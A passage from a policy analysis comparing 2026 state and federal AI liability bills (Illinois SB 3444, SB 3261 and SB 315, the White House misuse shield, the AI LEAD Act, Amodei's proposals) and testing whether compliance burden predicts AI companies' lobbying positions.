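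The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek it. The Act gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights unchanged.

### The same disaster under each bill

Suppose a man with some chemistry training gets a frontier model to help him make a nerve agent, kills 150 people with it, and has no money to pay damages. The developer had published every report and followed its own safety plan. But it had saved $2 million by using a weaker filter than its main rivals did, and its model answered questions that theirs would have refused.

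Under SB 3444, the families would have had to prove recklessness to recover anything from the developer. They might have been able to prove it if managers knew that the filter let weapons questions through. If the managers had never looked closely, they were probably only negligent, so the shield could have rewarded them for not investigating. The families, their insurers and the public would have borne the losses.

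SB 3261 would not have prevented the families from suing for negligence. Under the bill, the attorney general might also have sought up to $1 million for the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Publishing every report would not have been a complete defence.

Under SB 315, the developer would owe the state nothing if it had reported the incident on time. The families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the filter was unreasonably weak and persuade the court that the man's crime didn't end the developer's responsibility. The audit might help the developer look careful, even though the auditor hadn't judged whether the filter was good enough.

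The table shows what the developer would owe in this case and in two variations.

| What happened | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed its plan and 150 people died | Nothing, unless reckless | Damages if negligent, and perhaps a penalty | Damages if negligent |
| It followed its plan and 60 people died, with little other damage | Damages if negligent | Damages if negligent, and perhaps a penalty | Damages if negligent |
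| It broke its plan before release and 150 people died | Damages if negligent | Damages if negligent, and a penalty | Damages if negligent, and a penalty |

If the families claimed $10 million for each death, the total would be $1.5 billion. With a one in five chance of losing, the developer's expected cost would be $300 million, and SB 3444 would have removed nearly all of it. By contrast, the highest penalty for a single violation of SB 315 is $3 million. The amount a developer would pay after a disaster therefore depends almost entirely on ordinary negligence law, which SB 315 left unchanged and SB 3444 would have displaced.

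### How the companies' positions changed

In April, OpenAI testified for SB 3444. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, said she wanted federal rules in place of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Quartz (2026). Another spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land saw this as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

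Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in the middle of the month. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency legislation shouldn't provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Miller.

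OpenAI changed its position in mid-May, when Niedermeyer told the state Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been "silent on the provision" about liability. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

Niedermeyer's account is hard to accept in full. SB 3444 didn't require developers to publish anything, because publication was only a condition for getting the shield. Without the shield, the bill would have done almost nothing, so it's unclear what else there was to support. OpenAI may have valued the bill mainly as a step towards common rules, as she said, but it must have known that the shield was the central provision.

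Cunningham, the shield's sponsor, had by then also turned to other AI bills. On May 13 he presented a package of eight that included SB 315, according to Schweikert's *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee on May 22, according to the bill's official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 had no recorded vote as of mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

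The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on May 27, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois House Passes SB 315, 110-0* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). He warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald.

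### The fight over the audits

The trade groups focused on the audit requirement, which California and New York didn't have. At a committee hearing on May 20, TechNet's Ninia Linero said the bill would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Senate Republican leader John Curran had already joked that the first version would let his next-door neighbour be an auditor.

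He had a point, since that version required only that audits follow "best practices". Legislators then added the rules on competence and conflicts of interest, and delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI had all asked for or recommended changes, but the public record doesn't show who wanted which changes.

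NetChoice still objected after the amendments. In her testimony for the group, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) argued that no recognised methods, licences or qualified firms existed for the audits, so developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a fine. She asked the House to remove the audits, or at least study whether they were feasible before requiring them. In June NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto the bill, mainly for the same reason.

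The shortage of auditors is a real problem, and California's legislators had planned to wait until 2030 to require audits because of it. But much of the audit is simpler than Bos suggests. An auditor doesn't need a national standard for AI safety to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Judging a developer's internal controls takes more expertise, and two auditors might well disagree about them.

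Several of her other objections don't apply to SB 315. She asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be an "unreasonable" risk and criticised the definition of harm to children, but those terms are in SB 3261. Her complaint that "meaningful" human oversight is undefined does apply to SB 315, which uses the term to help define a catastrophic risk.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, but start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit. His worry about companies that adapt other people's models is better founded. The Act counts the computing used for the original training as well as any later changes, so a small company that fine-tuned a downloadable frontier model might count as a frontier developer. It would have to publish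 a short report and disclose incidents, although the Act's main penalties apply only to large developers.

### What the burden claim explains

The burden claim predicts OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in April, because the bill would have spared the company potentially enormous damages. The claim also fits the behaviour of the trade groups TechNet and NetChoice, which directed most of their criticism at the audits, the main new work in the audit bill. The American Innovators Network fits less well, since the audits don't bind most of the companies it speaks for, but it may have feared that they would later.

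Anthropic's burden under SB 3444 doesn't predict its opposition to the bill. The shield would have covered Anthropic too, so a company that cared only about its own burden should have supported it or kept quiet. In 2024, Anthropic had also asked California's legislators to keep developers' liability for catastrophes. The simplest explanation is that it believes developers should face that liability. But Munis describes a continuing feud between the two companies, and experts had told her the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by attacking it and embarrassed a rival.

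Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is also evidence against the burden claim, since that bill had stricter rules on catastrophes than any state had enacted. The chatbot rules would probably have burdened OpenAI more, because OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT while Anthropic's terms restrict Claude to adults.

It's harder to explain why both companies endorsed SB 315. Yearly audits are the heaviest routine duty in any of the three state laws, and Transformer reports that New York dropped them from an earlier bill because of industry opposition. The companies endorsed SB 315 before either chamber had voted, when it might still have failed. The audits were then due to start in January 2027, less than eight months away, so the later delay can't be the main reason for their support.

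One possible reason the companies backed audits is that the burden is still small for companies of their size. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a developer just above the threshold, but 0.025% from one with $20 billion. A large developer might even welcome a cost that weighs more on smaller rivals. At that price, a company could also save money by skipping the audit and paying the fine, at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine would do little to deter this, though the damage to the company's reputation probably would. Small costs therefore explain why the companies could tolerate audits, but not why they publicly backed them.

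Public criticism better explains why OpenAI abandoned the shield. SB 3444 would have benefited the company as much in May as in April, but by May people had noticed it. OpenAI effectively acknowledged this when Niedermeyer complained that some had taken its testimony as an endorsement of "a no liability framework". OpenAI also lost very little by dropping a bill that was not advancing. It could then have stayed silent on SB 315, but supporting a bill that safety groups liked was a good way to repair its reputation.

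OpenAI emphasised its wish for a single national standard when arguing for both SB 3444 and SB 315. The two bills had almost opposite effects on liability, so OpenAI may have cared more about common rules than about either bill's details. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three state laws now form "essentially a national framework". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state, which prevents a patchwork of city rules.

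But the audits made the three states' laws less alike, as Kudon complained. A company that wanted only uniformity should have asked Illinois to remove them. A company that accepted them may have decided that one audit would satisfy any state that copied Illinois, or that a fairly mild law would make stricter ones less likely. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that modest rules like these might get "locked in as the long-term norm".

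The Act lets companies follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires equivalent outside audits. Congress could also override the Illinois law altogether, and some federal proposals would go further by barring penalties on developers when other people misuse their models.

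## Federal proposals of 2026: limiting developers' liability and adding to their duties

A few weeks before OpenAI testified for the Illinois liability shield, the White House asked Congress to protect developers across the country. The White House (2026) published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of recommendations with no legal force, on March 20. The administration wants Congress to stop states from:

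- regulating AI development, which it considers an inherently interstate matter;
- unduly burdening people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI; and
- penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

States could still enforce general laws against AI companies, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

The administration is tougher on people who publish deepfakes than on AI developers. It praises the TAKE IT DOWN Act and suggests a federal right against distributing AI-generated replicas of someone's voice or likeness without permission, with exceptions for satire and news. Publishers of deepfakes would remain liable, while states would have less power to act against the companies whose models made them.

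The Senate had already rejected a blunter proposal in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as the law firm Proskauer (2026) notes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reported in June that only the Department of Justice had met its deadline, by setting up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department still hadn't published its evaluation of "onerous" state laws.

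### How a misuse shield would work

Suppose the man who faked a nude of his colleague used a general image editor, and their state let her sue the company that made it. Under the White House proposal, the company could argue that the man broke the law and that the state can't penalise the company for what he did. She could still sue him if she could find him.

Section 230 doesn't protect a website from liability for content that it is itself "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating. An image editor arguably creates the picture, so its maker might not be protected. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, writes that no company has yet seriously raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. When a radio host sued OpenAI over a false claim that ChatGPT had made about him, OpenAI won on ordinary defamation grounds. Tran suggests that companies would rather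 not risk a ruling that AI output isn't speech.

The proposed shield would avoid that question because it depends on who broke the law, not on who created the content. The shield could therefore also protect a developer whose model helped someone make a weapon.

Gun makers have had similar protection since 2005, when Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most civil suits against them over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue a maker that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. The families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook school sued Remington over its advertising, and in 2022 its insurers paid them $73 million. Victims can also sue over a defective design, but not if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime. If Congress copied that last rule for AI, people shown in deepfakes could rarely sue a developer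 over a missing safeguard, because the publisher would usually have committed a crime.

This comparison, like the engine comparison that opponents of SB 1047 made, fits downloadable models better than an image editor that a company runs on its own servers.

*Where We Are Headed Part II*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, defends limits on liability with a story about a man who finds a spring whose water makes people intelligent. If he were liable for everything his customers did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to sell the water. The post says that courts might eventually settle on a standard of reasonable care that protects most firms, but that this would probably not help much in practice. Its example is a start-up that turns a frontier model into a sales agent and sells it to another company, which leaves the model's developer two steps away from whatever the agent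 does.

This is a good argument against strict liability for misuse but a weaker one against negligence liability. The White House proposal does not distinguish between careful and careless developers.

### Misuse or defective design

The hardest cases are those where a user broke the law and the company could have built the product differently. The table shows how the proposal might affect four state actions against the maker of an image editor.

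| State action | Effect of the proposal |
|---|---|
| The state makes the company pay because a user published a fake nude | Blocked |
| The victim sues for negligence because the company left out a filter that its rivals had | Disputed: negligence is a general law, but the harm came through a user's crime |
| The state fines the company for advertising the editor as a way to undress women | Probably allowed, because the company itself misled or harmed consumers |
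| The state requires a nudity filter and fines any company without one | Allowed by the misuse rule, but perhaps blocked as regulation of AI development |

Minnesota's nudification law is closest to the last row, since it can apply even if the user did nothing unlawful.

Tran gives a clearer example from California, where SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. A company without one has broken its own duty, whatever its users did. But if a state required companies to keep monitoring users and adapt their safeguards, a developer could argue that the state was punishing it for what users did. Tran expects legislators to respond by writing narrow rules that are easy to defend.

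Keeping general laws may protect victims less than it seems to. Just Security points out that chatbot companies sued over suicides argue that product liability doesn't apply because chatbots are services, and that the companies owe no duty of care under negligence law. If courts accepted both arguments and Congress blocked laws written specifically for AI, many victims would have no claim.

The proposal also leaves open what developers would have to do in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that when Congress overrides state laws, it normally replaces them with a federal rule, and that the Supreme Court requires any such override to be part of a federal scheme regulating private conduct. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard and no new rulemaking body.

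### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a nearly opposite proposal in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, which would defeat the argument that a chatbot is only a service. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. Parents can sue the manufacturer if such a car injures their child.

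According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer could be liable for a defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or, under a form of strict liability, an unreasonably dangerous product. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it.

Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could all sue within four years. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, adds that the bill would cover harm that happened before it became law, which raises questions of fairness. The bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

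Under this bill, the colleague would argue that an editor without a filter was defectively designed. The company would answer that the man's decision, not its design, caused the harm. Courts often ask whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse, and after the Grok images of January 2026, the maker of an image editor would find it difficult to say it couldn't. But the colleague might still lose, because the bill requires the company's carelessness to be a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct one.

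The bill would burden developers heavily because of who could sue and how little some plaintiffs would have to prove, although it would require no tests or reports in advance. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

Google told the administration in March 2025 that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. The White House proposed both policies a year later, though that doesn't show that Google persuaded it.

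Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took nearly the opposite view in November 2026. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect them from liability. He also thinks states should be free to go further than Congress on safety in most areas. This conflicts with the White House proposal, but he was defending existing liability law, not endorsing the AI LEAD Act.

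### Anthropic's requests for binding rules

Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws until June 2026, when it called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. Amodei said that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, had shown that transparency was no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

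In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" went further and argued that AI progress should slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes three steps: evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI.

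They were agreeing with a general call to slow down, much of which companies could carry out voluntarily. "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on November 30, is about legislation. Amodei proposes that:

1. developers assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as releasing them;
2. government agencies or licensed outsiders test advanced models;
3. outside evaluators have access to companies much like that of employees;
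4. companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors; and
5. the government can block training or use of a model whose abilities have passed set thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The September supporters haven't necessarily accepted these rules. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Companies could agree on that goal and still disagree about every one of Amodei's rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

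Anthropic already does some of what it wants the law to require. It has begun assessing the risks of internal training and use, and it works with evaluators inside the company. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The proposed legal wait would be four to six times as long.

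Mowshowitz suspects the first two rules would be easy to evade. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use. A company could similarly write a risk assessment that satisfied the law without changing anything.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that takes his side. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors. In August 2026 Sacks predicted that federal testing would work like a "DMV for AI", with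 models queuing for approval like drivers at a licensing office.

After Amodei's September essay, Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission because they had a "duopoly" on the most advanced models. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said they already had selfish reasons to be careful, since they could owe huge damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He accused them of wanting a regulatory process that "supersedes product liability".

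Amodei replies to the argument about permission that voluntary promises aren't enough, since one company that breaks its promises could endanger the public. A company that waits alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and waits 75 days before using its newest model for research. If its research stopped completely, it would lose five-sixths of its lead. If the law made both companies wait, Anthropic would keep its lead. The rule would therefore help both a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and one that only wanted to stay ahead.

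The accusation about liability doesn't fit Anthropic's proposals, because Amodei wants the new rules in addition to existing liability. It would be a fairer criticism of the Illinois shield. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the White House framework, which could remove some of the legal risk that Sacks relies on. If a hacker used a model to attack a hospital, the developer might argue that the hacker was the third party who broke the law.

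Sacks also worries about smaller companies. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had given to some congressional offices leaked, and Sacks warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The draft set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

In August, Amodei had argued that rules can bind the leading companies more tightly and so help smaller ones catch up, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*. Anthropic's June proposal, for instance, covered only developers that passed a computing threshold and also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups would meet either financial test. But Anthropic also proposed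 eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on a model's abilities, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing over time. That could bring in smaller companies later, as Sacks fears.

### The voluntary accord

Trump preferred to let companies regulate themselves. On September 29, 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's new name for AI) with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to:

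- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too; and
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

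These outside auditors should start work a year before Illinois requires audits. But a company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment, whereas Illinois can penalise a developer that skips its audit.

Meta's position fits the burden claim well. It fought SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits enforced by the attorney general. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord, which includes outside audits but no enforcement, "a significant positive step" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that Meta's earlier efforts to govern itself seemed designed to hold off government scrutiny. Anthropic also signed the accord, but Amodei later asked for binding rules.

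### Whether the requests refute the burden claim

In its simple form, the burden claim fails to predict Anthropic's behaviour. The company asked for heavier duties than any state has enacted, and it would have to carry out all of them. A defender could reply that companies care about their burden relative to their rivals'. That claim is weaker and almost impossible to disprove unless someone specifies in advance which rivals the rules are expected to hurt.

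The rules Anthropic has asked for provide some evidence of its motives. If it wanted only to burden its rivals, it would ask the law to require only what it already does. Its requests for risk assessments and inside evaluators fit that pattern, but the 60-to-90-day wait doesn't. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, without waiting for a law to require it. The delay probably set it back somewhat, although it had gone public two weeks before the announcement and may have wanted to reassure investors and the public.

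Its position on liability is better evidence of sincerity, because Amodei asked Congress for new duties and rejected immunity. A company seeking protection would offer to accept new duties in exchange for immunity, which is roughly what the Illinois shield provided.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's leaked draft bill preserved states' common law on liability but would override some state AI laws, partly because some members of Congress wouldn't support a bill that didn't. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption language and was still working out whether Amodei's newer ideas could become law. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft fell far short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic says would justify preemption. So Anthropic asked for less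 in private than in public, which could be ordinary bargaining or a sign that it gives up little by making its public demands.

Amodei may also have risked little by making his demands, because Trump had already rejected a slowdown and can veto any bill. Some new law may also have seemed likely after large Democratic gains in November's elections, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to propose a version it can accept. Amodei's plan is much milder than the ban on superintelligent AI that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed.

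A pending bill would provide better evidence. If legislators raised Anthropic's costs more than its competitors', or removed preemption while keeping the duties, and Anthropic still supported the bill, it would be hard to attribute that support to a wish to bind rivals. If Anthropic instead supported an amendment that weakened liability, Sacks would seem closer to right. Earlier drafts and lobbying records would also help, because a company has less reason to manage its image in private.

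### What has become law

Congress hasn't enacted the White House framework, Amodei's plan or the AI LEAD Act, which is still in committee. No federal statute yet gives frontier developers a general duty to test their models or protects them from liability for misuse, so the state laws and ordinary liability rules still apply.

Several other bills would add duties. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require yearly audits of large developers and override some state laws. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their safety plans were adequate, which no state law requires. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, says this last requirement applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent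 at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. It cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support the bill's regulatory provisions. That support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden start-ups, although OpenAI may value the override of state laws.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which cites Reuters. The government can already restrict models in some circumstances. According to the same article, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company had to block everyone because it couldn't check users' citizenship.

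Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, have a better chance than a strong standalone safety bill.

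## The cases compared: does the burden predict the position?

The burden claim predicts that an AI company will accept a law that burdens it little and fight one that burdens it heavily. Anthropic's requests for heavier federal duties and X's lawsuits over election deepfakes don't fit this prediction. How much those exceptions matter depends on how often the prediction holds in the other cases.

### The laws side by side

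Google, Meta and Elon Musk's companies build models and also run platforms, so one column of the table covers both roles.

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Standard of fault | Work before any harm | Maximum penalty | Who can sue | Developers and platforms | Trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Publishers, platforms | Knowledge; for platforms, ignoring a notice | Reporting process | 3 years in prison; $53,088 per violation | Prosecutors, FTC | Google, Meta, Microsoft, X, TikTok and Snap backed it | TechNet, SIIA and U.S. Chamber backed it |
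| DEFIANCE Act (pending) | People who make, share or request fakes | Knowledge or recklessness | None | $250,000, or losses and profits | Victims | Microsoft, OpenAI and Snap backed it | SIIA backed an earlier version |
| NO FAKES Act (pending) | Publishers, platforms, makers of purpose-built tools | Knowledge | Removal system | $750,000 per work, or losses and profits | Person imitated, record companies | OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok backed it | NetChoice opposed it |
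| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026, suspended) | Owners of tools that can nudify | Strict liability | None named; filters in practice | $500,000 per use; triple losses | Attorney general, person shown | xAI sued | None known |
| California AB 2655 (2024, struck down) | Large platforms | Ignoring a report | Reporting process | Court orders, no fines | Candidates, officials | X sued | None known |
| Minnesota election deepfake law (2023) | People who spread fakes | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent | None | Jail | Prosecutors, among others | X sued | None known |
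| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers | Reasonable care | Safety plan, tests, yearly audit | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost, plus damages | Attorney general | OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it; Anthropic opposed it, then mildly favoured it; Musk favoured it | CalChamber, TechNet, SIIA and NetChoice opposed it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developers | Breaking its rules or the company's own plan | Safety plan, reports | $1 million | Attorney general | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta praised it once signed | CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless amended |
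| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developers | Lack of appropriate safeguards | Safety plan | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general | Anthropic's co-founder criticised it | CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Developers | As SB 53 | Safety plan, reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | Anthropic and OpenAI praised it once signed | None known |
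| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | Nobody; it shields developers | Recklessness | Optional plan and report | None | Victims, if the developer was reckless | OpenAI backed it, then disowned the shield; Anthropic opposed it | None known |
| Illinois SB 3261 (stalled) | Developers, chatbot providers | Unreasonable risk | Safety plan, safeguards, yearly audit | Probably $1 million | Attorney general | Anthropic backed it | None known |
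| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Developers | As SB 53 | Safety plan, reports, yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | TechNet and NetChoice opposed it |
| White House misuse shield (proposed) | Nobody; it limits the states | None | None | None | Victims, under general laws | Google had asked for something similar | None known |
| AI LEAD Act (pending) | Developers, deployers | Carelessness; strict liability for some claims | None | Damages | Victims, attorneys general | None known | None known |
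| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Developers | Not specified | Risk assessments, outside tests, 60-to-90-day wait | Not specified | Government could block a model | Anthropic proposed it | None known |

### Counting hits and misses

For this comparison, a law is heavy for a company if it lets injured people sue companies of that kind over what users do, or lets a court decide that the company's precautions weren't good enough. Otherwise it is light. By this rule, HF 1606, SB 1047 and SB 3261 are heavy for developers. NO FAKES is heavy for platforms but light for OpenAI, because it would shield general-purpose tools.

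The count covers six groups that build models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Musk's companies. It includes lawsuits against laws and positions companies took on bills before the outcome was decided. It excludes OpenAI's and Meta's praise for SB 53, which came after Newsom had signed it. Anthropic isn't counted on the June version of the RAISE Act because it took no formal position. A company that changed its position counts twice. The total is 24 positions, 15 in favour and nine against.

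The original predictions didn't cover a bill that would reduce a company's burden, as SB 3444 would have. For that bill, burden predicts support, while a sincere fear of catastrophe predicts opposition.

| Explanation | Right | Wrong | No clear prediction | Cases of opposition predicted, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | 16 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Beliefs about risk | 16 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Existing compliance | 14 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
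| Cost of opposing victims | 7 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Free-speech principle | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Cost to competitors | 13 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Burden correctly predicted 16 positions, only one more than guessing "support" every time would have, because companies mostly speak up about bills they like. Burden is better than the rival predictors at predicting opposition. It correctly predicted xAI's suit over HF 1606 and the opposition of OpenAI, Google, Meta and (before the amendments) Anthropic to SB 1047.

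Beliefs about risk better explain why companies sometimes back laws that burden them heavily. Burden predicts none of the four cases of such support: Anthropic on SB 3261 and the amended SB 1047, Musk on SB 1047, and YouTube on NO FAKES. Beliefs predict all four, although YouTube's support probably had more to do with its copyright-matching system and its need for music.

Burden also predicts some companies' positions much better than others'. It correctly predicts 11 of the 13 positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but only 5 of the 11 positions of Anthropic and Musk's companies, whose leaders have been the most outspoken about AI risk.

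The evidence is also weak statistically. Companies opposed heavy laws in five of nine cases and light laws in four of 15. If burden made no difference and the nine cases of opposition fell at random among the 24 positions, at least five would involve heavy laws about one time in six. The evidence is weaker still because the positions aren't independent. For example, Google, Meta and X signed the same letter backing the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

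Some of the labels are also debatable. SB 315 might count as heavy because of its yearly audits, which would turn two correct predictions into misses. The DEFIANCE Act might count as heavy for tool-makers, which would add two more misses. NO FAKES might count as light for a platform with a good removal system, which would add one correct prediction. Depending on these choices, burden correctly predicts the position in 12 to 17 of the 24 cases.

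### Musk's companies and fake nudes

Comparisons that hold some factors constant are more useful than the totals. X endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, while xAI sued over Minnesota's HF 1606. The two companies have the same owner and the two laws address the same harm, but the Minnesota law imposes a much heavier burden.

But one law was federal and the other came from a state. Musk's companies sued over all three state deepfake laws in the table and backed the one federal law on which they took a position. The distinction between federal and state laws therefore fits all four positions, while burden fits only two. This may be partly because X could invoke Section 230 only against the state election laws. The distinction fails outside deepfakes, because Musk favoured SB 1047, a state bill.

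A federal version of HF 1606 would help separate these explanations. If xAI fought it, the law's burden or free-speech principles would look more important than a dislike of state laws.

### OpenAI and four frontier bills

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, praised SB 53 after Newsom signed it in 2025, and backed SB 3444 and then SB 315 in 2026. All four bills concerned roughly the same disasters, and OpenAI opposed only the one that imposed a duty of care. This looks like strong evidence that the burden predicts the position.

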